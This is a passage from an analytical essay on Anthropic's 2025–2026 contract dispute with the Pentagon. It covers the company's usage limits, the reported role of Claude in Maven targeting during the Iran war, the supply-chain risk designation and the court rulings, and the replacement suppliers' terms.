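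That fall, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked to be allowed to use it for all lawful purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Even the limit on autonomous weapons was somewhat flexible. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that Michael asked Amodei in December whether Anthropic would refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles on their way to the United States. Michael's claim about having to call Anthropic for an exception probably came from this exchange. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Anthropic's spokesman denied Michael's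 claim and said every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defense. *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense* also reports that the company offered to allow use for missile and cyber defense.

Anthropic's offer extended well beyond weapons. If Anthropic accepted every lawful use except two, it was also prepared to give up its ban on disinformation campaigns, at least where American law lets the military deceive a foreign enemy. In 2026, a LessWrong user drew that conclusion because Anthropic kept naming only two red lines. Others correctly replied that the help page still prohibited disinformation, but the user had a fair point about the terms on offer. Neither side showed that any agency had used Claude for disinformation.

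However, the offer was not a contract, and on 4 March 2026, after the government had turned against Anthropic, Michael was still sending Amodei draft language and writing "we are very close here". In her account of the working relationship, Lin gives no date for any change to the weapons limits, and the permitted uses she lists for January 2026 do not include targeting. Her list is incomplete, so the omission doesn't prove that the terms prohibited targeting.

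At some point between the fall of 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic was willing to give up most of its limits on weapons, but there is no public contract in which it did so. The nearest thing to one is Amodei's statement of 26 February that, if the Pentagon decided to replace Claude, the models would stay available "on the expansive terms we have proposed" for as long as the Pentagon needed them.

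The remaining restriction on weapons was also much narrower than the earlier one. In June 2024, Anthropic said its restrictions on the use of weapons would remain, and did not mention whether a person was involved. By February 2026, it objected only to fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei defined as those that remove humans entirely and automate both "selecting and engaging targets". He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy.

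### Claude and Maven in Iran

The United States began its attack on Iran on 28 February 2026, a day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The military kept using Claude during the six-month phase-out. Tangermann reports in *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It* that commanders told The Washington Post they would keep it until they had a replacement.

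The Post published the most detailed account of how Claude was used. In the version reprinted by The News, three people familiar with Maven said the system, which had Claude embedded in it, was helping to provide real-time targeting and prioritize targets. While commanders were planning the attack, Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, added that Maven also recommends weapons. Two of the Post's sources said that over the previous year, Claude and Maven together had developed into a tool used daily across most of the military.

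American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defense targets.

Much less is known about Claude's own part. In nearly all these accounts, Maven suggests, locates and ranks targets. The Inquirer's sources said only that Claude powered the American version "in part", and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, spoke of "a variety of advanced AI tools". The Wall Street Journal made the strongest claim about Claude. According to Tangermann, it reported that the Pentagon had used Claude to select targets in Iran. This conflicts with Defense One's account of Claude as an interface to Maven's other tools.

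There is good evidence that Claude was part of Maven during the war and that people used it routinely. Nobody has shown publicly that it chose a particular target or produced the rankings. Claude probably did not work out the coordinates, which other tools could take from imagery and sensor data, but it could have done some of the ranking.

Whether this use stayed within the 2024 limits depends partly on what Claude did. If it only turned an officer's question into a database search, its work was close to intelligence analysis, but if it ranked sites for bombing, its work was much closer to the use of weapons. The ban on battlefield management would apply to either job, at least when the targets were people.

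Anthropic wrote in its complaint that the same model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. This is a reason to worry about the rankings, because two officers who asked for the ten most important sites might get different lists. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told the Post that AI let the military prepare targeting packages "at machine speed rather than human speed". He also said that AI makes mistakes and that people need to check its output when lives depend on it.

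### Amodei on the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026). Several investigations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. As of June, the Pentagon was investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

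A Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei that month whether Claude had played a role in the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic had no access and did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He added that Anthropic's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought the military had followed it. *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls* (Paul, 2026) quotes him as saying that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines".

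The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether the military had obeyed the principle if he did not know how it had used the model. The objection is right if he was making a claim about what happened in Minab. He may have meant only that nobody crossed a red line if officers used Claude in the way the press described and a person approved the strike. This is correct, since the red line covers only weapons that select and attack targets without a person. But that also means nobody would have crossed it if Claude had put the school on a target list and a tired officer had approved it.

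Amodei also answered a narrower question than the 2024 terms raise. The ban on the use of weapons had no exception for cases in which a human made the final decision, as a human does in almost every missile strike. Under the June 2024 announcement, a model that helped choose a target for a Tomahawk missile would have been doing prohibited work even if it chose correctly.

His principle also does not specify how carefully the person has to check. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, warned that targeting could become so fast that human approval would be little more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, raised a similar concern: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

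A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. This overstates the time pressure, because many officers work at the same time and planners had picked some of the targets before the war began. The average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

Anthropic has publicly described a stricter standard of human review for mortgage recommendations than for air strikes. Under its current Usage Policy, a customer that uses Claude to recommend whether someone should get a mortgage must have a qualified person "meaningfully review" the recommendation, with the authority to change it. The 2024 version also required a qualified professional to review such decisions. For air strikes, Amodei has said publicly only that a human decides. The military has its own procedures for approving strikes, and its contracts may say more, but Anthropic has not publicly identified a standard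 of review that it required for targeting.

### Breach, permission or amendment

The Pentagon or Palantir may have broken the contract. This is plausible because the published terms kept the ban on the use of weapons and, according to Tangermann, Claude was part of Maven by the end of 2024. Yet both sides of a bitter dispute said that the military had kept to the rules. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios so in February, and Amodei said much the same about Minab. Michael had written that the contract allowed the use that an Anthropic executive had questioned, apparently the one in the Maduro raid.

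Both had reasons to say this. Anthropic wanted to keep its customer and avoid admitting that its rules had failed, and Michael was unlikely to accuse his own department. But an example of the Pentagon ignoring its contract would have helped Anthropic explain why it insisted on written limits. So Anthropic probably did not regard the use of Claude in Maven as a breach. Individual users may still have exceeded the terms, and Anthropic could not have seen them do it.

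Another possibility is that the terms allowed targeting work from the beginning. Anthropic's later statements can give that impression. In its complaint, Anthropic says its policy has "always" prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei wrote that its contracts had never included them. Both statements are consistent with the 2024 policy, since its broad ban on weapons work included autonomous weapons. But neither covers the other uses that Anthropic used to prohibit.

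A better argument is that armies have long treated the study of possible targets as intelligence work. On this view, an officer who asks Claude which Iranian radar stations matter most is analyzing foreign intelligence, and the use of a weapon begins only when someone orders the strike. The argument would cover summaries of reports for military planners. It doesn't fit a ranked list of sites to bomb as well, and Anthropic's examples in June 2024 included nothing like such a list.

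The most likely explanation is that the parties agreed to change the terms. The evidence for this is good for offensive cyber operations, since Lin's findings for January 2026 differ from what Anthropic announced in 2024, but circumstantial for targeting. Anthropic acknowledged modifying the terms for the Pentagon and offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Amodei also spoke approvingly of operational planning and, two days before the war, promised the Pentagon the "expansive terms" during any transition. After that public promise, Anthropic could hardly have called the use of Claude in Iran a breach, even if nobody had signed a new agreement.

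The timing is the weak point, because the Post's sources described a tool that had grown over the previous year, so people were using Claude in Maven well before the negotiations of late 2025. Anthropic may have loosened the terms earlier, perhaps when the Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025, but that makes it harder to explain why Michael found them so restrictive that August. Perhaps the terms allowed planning and analysis but were vague about targeting, and nobody raised the question until the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use.

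The reported use in Iran therefore probably complied with whatever terms were in force, but it went beyond the limits Anthropic had publicly described in 2024. Anthropic had reserved the right in writing to renegotiate. It was less open about the result, since its help page still listed the old restrictions more than two weeks into the war. The dated text of the addendum would show when the change happened. If the addendum already allowed targeting when Palantir first put Claude into Maven, the employee who reassured LessWrong readers in November 2024 was already mistaken then.

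## Whether supplying the military gave Anthropic influence

In 2024, Hubinger defended the partnership as a way for people worried about AI to engage with the government. This argument justifies selling Claude to the military only if the sales gave Anthropic some say in how the military used AI. A less hopeful prediction is that a military dependent on one company will resent its conditions and find another supplier. Events in 2025 and 2026 tested both ideas, but the results are harder to interpret because a new administration took office less than three months after the deal.

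### From accepted limits to an ultimatum

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits at first. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for military work always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in force, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects and gave it the agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a national security risk until the government turned against Anthropic in late February 2026.

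In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Extending the demand to all suppliers must have made it harder for Michael to grant Anthropic an exception.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance was out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule them out forever, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make the technology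 more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

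At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal notice in March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

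Being a supplier got Amodei a meeting with the defense secretary and three months of emails with Michael, but neither changed the Pentagon's position. Anthropic made most of the concessions, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Hubinger's argument.

Anthropic also gave up some of its bargaining power. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and after the designation he promised to provide Claude at a nominal price, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the move took. This was probably the responsible choice during a war, but it meant officials could reject Anthropic's terms without worrying that the company would cut them off.

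### The case against limits set by suppliers

The Pentagon presented the dispute as a matter of principle, stating that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Michael told CBS News that federal law and the Pentagon's own policies already ruled out the two uses that worried Anthropic. He added that people "have to trust your military", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*.

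If the law already prohibits both uses, writing the same limits into a contract should burden the Pentagon very little. Michael's argument also relies partly on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. It doesn't address Amodei's point about purchased data, because Amodei was worried about surveillance that is legal.

Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said contractors don't usually tell the Pentagon how to use their products, because it would then have to negotiate possible uses in every contract. The problem would be worse in a system like Maven, where several models might handle parts of the same job under different rules. But McGinn also called AI new and largely untested. Two limits agreed in advance are also much easier to manage than a long list.

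The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, was more concerned with reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know in advance what a tool will do. That is a good reason to want clear terms and thorough testing, or to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop other defense contractors from using Claude.

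Michael also objected to the model's values. In March, he told CNBC that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because it had a "different policy preference" built in, according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*. He thought this could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armor. He did not explain how a contractor's use of Claude would make body armor less effective, given that the military tests it before buying.

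Michael had made a more concrete complaint by November, saying in another CNBC interview that Anthropic's terms of service prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, which is much of what defense contractors do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview. His description is accurate for Anthropic's ordinary Usage Policy, and a contractor that designs missiles has good reason to avoid a tool it may not use for missiles. But Anthropic had offered to waive most of those restrictions, at least for the Pentagon itself.

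### Palantir in the middle

Palantir was selling the Pentagon a product that depended partly on another company's rules. *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) explained that if the government banned Claude, or if Anthropic's terms kept it out of classified work, Palantir would have to rebuild parts of AIP around other models in the middle of its contracts.

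Karp sided with the military. At an investors' conference in March, he warned that if technology companies took away white-collar jobs and also let the military down, the government would nationalize their technology. He may be right that voters would support nationalization, but a political prediction doesn't show that Anthropic's two limits were unreasonable. Karp also said he had been "heavily involved" in questions about what could be deployed and where, but he did not explain what he had done.

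The partnership's design weakened Anthropic's position too. AIP can run on different language models, which made it easier for the Pentagon to adopt Claude in 2024 and to replace it in 2026. If Anthropic had built its own system for analysts, removing Claude would have meant replacing the whole system. Palantir kept the platform, the connections to the agencies' data and the relationship with the customer.

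### What the courts could change

The court rulings did not return Anthropic to Pentagon systems. Judge Lin struck down one designation in August, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but the appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government "only had to win once" to keep Anthropic out.

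Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court was still pending in late November. The company argues that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November, the government opposed the request, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, but based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

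The courts can protect Anthropic from punishment for its terms, but even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to accept those terms or buy Claude. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor.

### Conflicting accounts of the removal

The six months ended in late August, but the Pentagon did not say until 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People with different interests in the matter have described what happened in between.

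A week after Trump's order, Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quoted Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a source close to Palantir. Vincent (2026) reported Michael's comments to reporters at a defense industry conference in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The BBC interviewed contractors and former officials for a story that MyJoyOnline republished. Stan (2026) covered Sankar's account on CBS in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

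| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Account | Reason for caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Source close to Palantir | Swapping models is "simple" | Covers installing a model, not rebuilding the work around it |
| March | Lauren Kahn | Software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" | A forecast at the start of the process |
| 10 September | Emil Michael | About 90% had moved, and all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" | He led the dispute and did not say what the 90% measured |
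| Early October | The BBC's sources | Claude was in use the week before, including in operations against Iran | Several were anonymous, and some had left the government |
| 5 October | The Pentagon | It "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" | No date for when use ended |
| 11 October | Shyam Sankar | Claude had "already been replaced", with no operational impact | Palantir sells the ability to switch models |

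If a tenth of the work remained on 10 September, Claude could still have been helping with research and intelligence gathering at the end of the month, so Michael and the BBC's sources may both be right on that point. Their accounts of Maven are harder to reconcile. The BBC's sources described Claude as embedded in Maven and still used in the war with Iran, while Michael said Maven had finished moving months earlier. The sources may have been describing Maven as they knew it before the move, or the operations may have used Claude through another system.

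The sources also said that Claude was still "widely used", which seems inconsistent with only a tenth of the migration remaining. But Michael's figure could be a share of systems, contracts or users, and a few remaining systems could have had thousands of users. The Pentagon issued its statement after the BBC asked about this continuing use, so the migration may have finished only days before the statement, or officials may have announced its end a little early.

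Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play". In March she had explained that officials have to remove each integration separately, that any replacement has to pass security reviews, and that people need to learn the new model's weaknesses. They may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones.

Sankar's claim is about the result, so it doesn't directly contradict hers. A migration can be slow and painful for the people doing it without disrupting operations, especially if the old model keeps running until the new one is ready. Still, he gave no evidence, and the kind of harm Kahn worried about would be easy to miss, because an analyst who trusts a bad summary from an unfamiliar model might never find out that it was wrong.

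Michael was more enthusiastic, saying Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. One official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that they could get as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The complaint was mainly about the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which lacked agents and email access, so the comparison is not evidence that Claude is the better model for Maven.

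### How far dependence explains the break

At the same conference, Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind. His remark supports the idea that customers try to escape dependence, as do the agreements the Pentagon signed with three of Anthropic's rivals in July 2025, before the argument over terms.

But the Pentagon could have fixed the problem Michael described by adding OpenAI and Google while keeping Claude. It removed Claude because Anthropic refused the two uses and, in Lin's view, because officials wanted to make an example of a company they considered arrogant.

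The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic some protection for a while. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes sense only if he thought the Pentagon needed Claude, and Trump's order to stop using it "immediately" included a six-month grace period for the same reason. The defense contractor Lockheed Martin told O'Brien and Toropin that it expected minimal effects from dropping Claude because it did not depend on any one supplier of language models. The Pentagon is now similarly independent of any one supplier, so the next company that objects to a military use will have less leverage than Anthropic had.

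### Intelligence agencies and Mythos

Even after the designation, the government still wanted Mythos, a line of Claude models unusually good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government to handle.

In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to attack foreign networks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it was using a supplier the department had blacklisted. If the report is right, those engineers may have learned more about classified use than Anthropic could through Palantir, though they would have been working under the agency's control.

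Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected the loss with the designation. However, one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees had used Claude, including Mythos, throughout the controversy.

It is unclear whether any of this use continues. The Pentagon's October statement made no exceptions, but when Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said, "Not for sort of war activities", nor for supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer doesn't rule out cyber defense or research, though he may have been speaking loosely in a live interview. Whether agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the CIA, still use Claude is a separate question, since Lin ruled against the broader federal ban.

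Anthropic's standing with the White House had improved by then. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and had "done what we asked". Michael replied the next day that the designation still stood. In the week before the Pentagon's October statement, Trump met Amodei twice and praised him in public.

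Those meetings probably had more to do with Mythos and Anthropic's growing importance than with two years of supplying Maven, because the White House became friendlier to the company while the Pentagon was removing Claude. A defender of engagement could still cite them as evidence of influence, but Lutnick's wording suggests that he thought Anthropic had moved toward the government.

### The replacement suppliers' terms

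Hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho count eight companies with such agreements by 1 May. Sankar said in October that users who build AI applications could choose among models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer has even less practical control over it than Anthropic had over Claude.

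OpenAI's terms are close to the ones the Pentagon had just rejected. Michigan Public reported that the day before the deadline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he wanted a deal that excluded domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without human approval. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hurriedly added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its staff. Altman admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

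In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts prohibited mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, those terms include one more restriction than Anthropic had insisted on.

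The Pentagon may have accepted this for one of two reasons. OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they sound, if its full contract defines them to prohibit only what is already illegal. Or they may be as strict as Anthropic's, and the Pentagon's real objection was to Anthropic's public criticism and the way it negotiated. The full contracts would settle this. What Google and xAI agreed to is also unclear, although Hegseth's January order required everyone to accept the "any lawful use" clause.

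OpenAI's limits are the best evidence that Anthropic had any influence on military AI. Altman already shared the two red lines and might have asked for them anyway, but the backlash that made him strengthen the deal came from people who had just watched Anthropic refuse. More than a million people a day were signing up for Claude that week. If this was influence, Anthropic got it by publicly risking its contract, which it could do only because it had started supplying the military in 2024.

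### Whether a refusal in 2024 would have mattered

The replacement of Claude is also a rough test of the argument that the government would have found another supplier if Anthropic had refused in 2024. By October 2026, several companies had taken over Claude's work and Pentagon officials claimed to be happier with them, so the military did not need Anthropic in the long run.

The test is less informative about November 2024. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American. (Microsoft's GPT-4 system was for the intelligence agencies.) OpenAI and Meta had both opened their models to defense work by the time of the Palantir deal, but for more than a year afterward neither was publicly known to have a model on those networks. They might have moved faster if Claude had not been there.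 Even so, a refusal by Anthropic could plausibly have left the military without a good model for many months, including those in which Claude became part of daily work in Maven.

The defenders' remaining argument is that the military was better off with a supplier that set limits. While Claude was the main model on those networks, the Pentagon had agreed in writing not to use it for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. If OpenAI had been the first supplier, in 2024, it might have asked for similar limits. Or it might have agreed to all lawful uses, as it reportedly did at first in 2026, and there would have been no rival's refusal to embarrass it into changing its mind.
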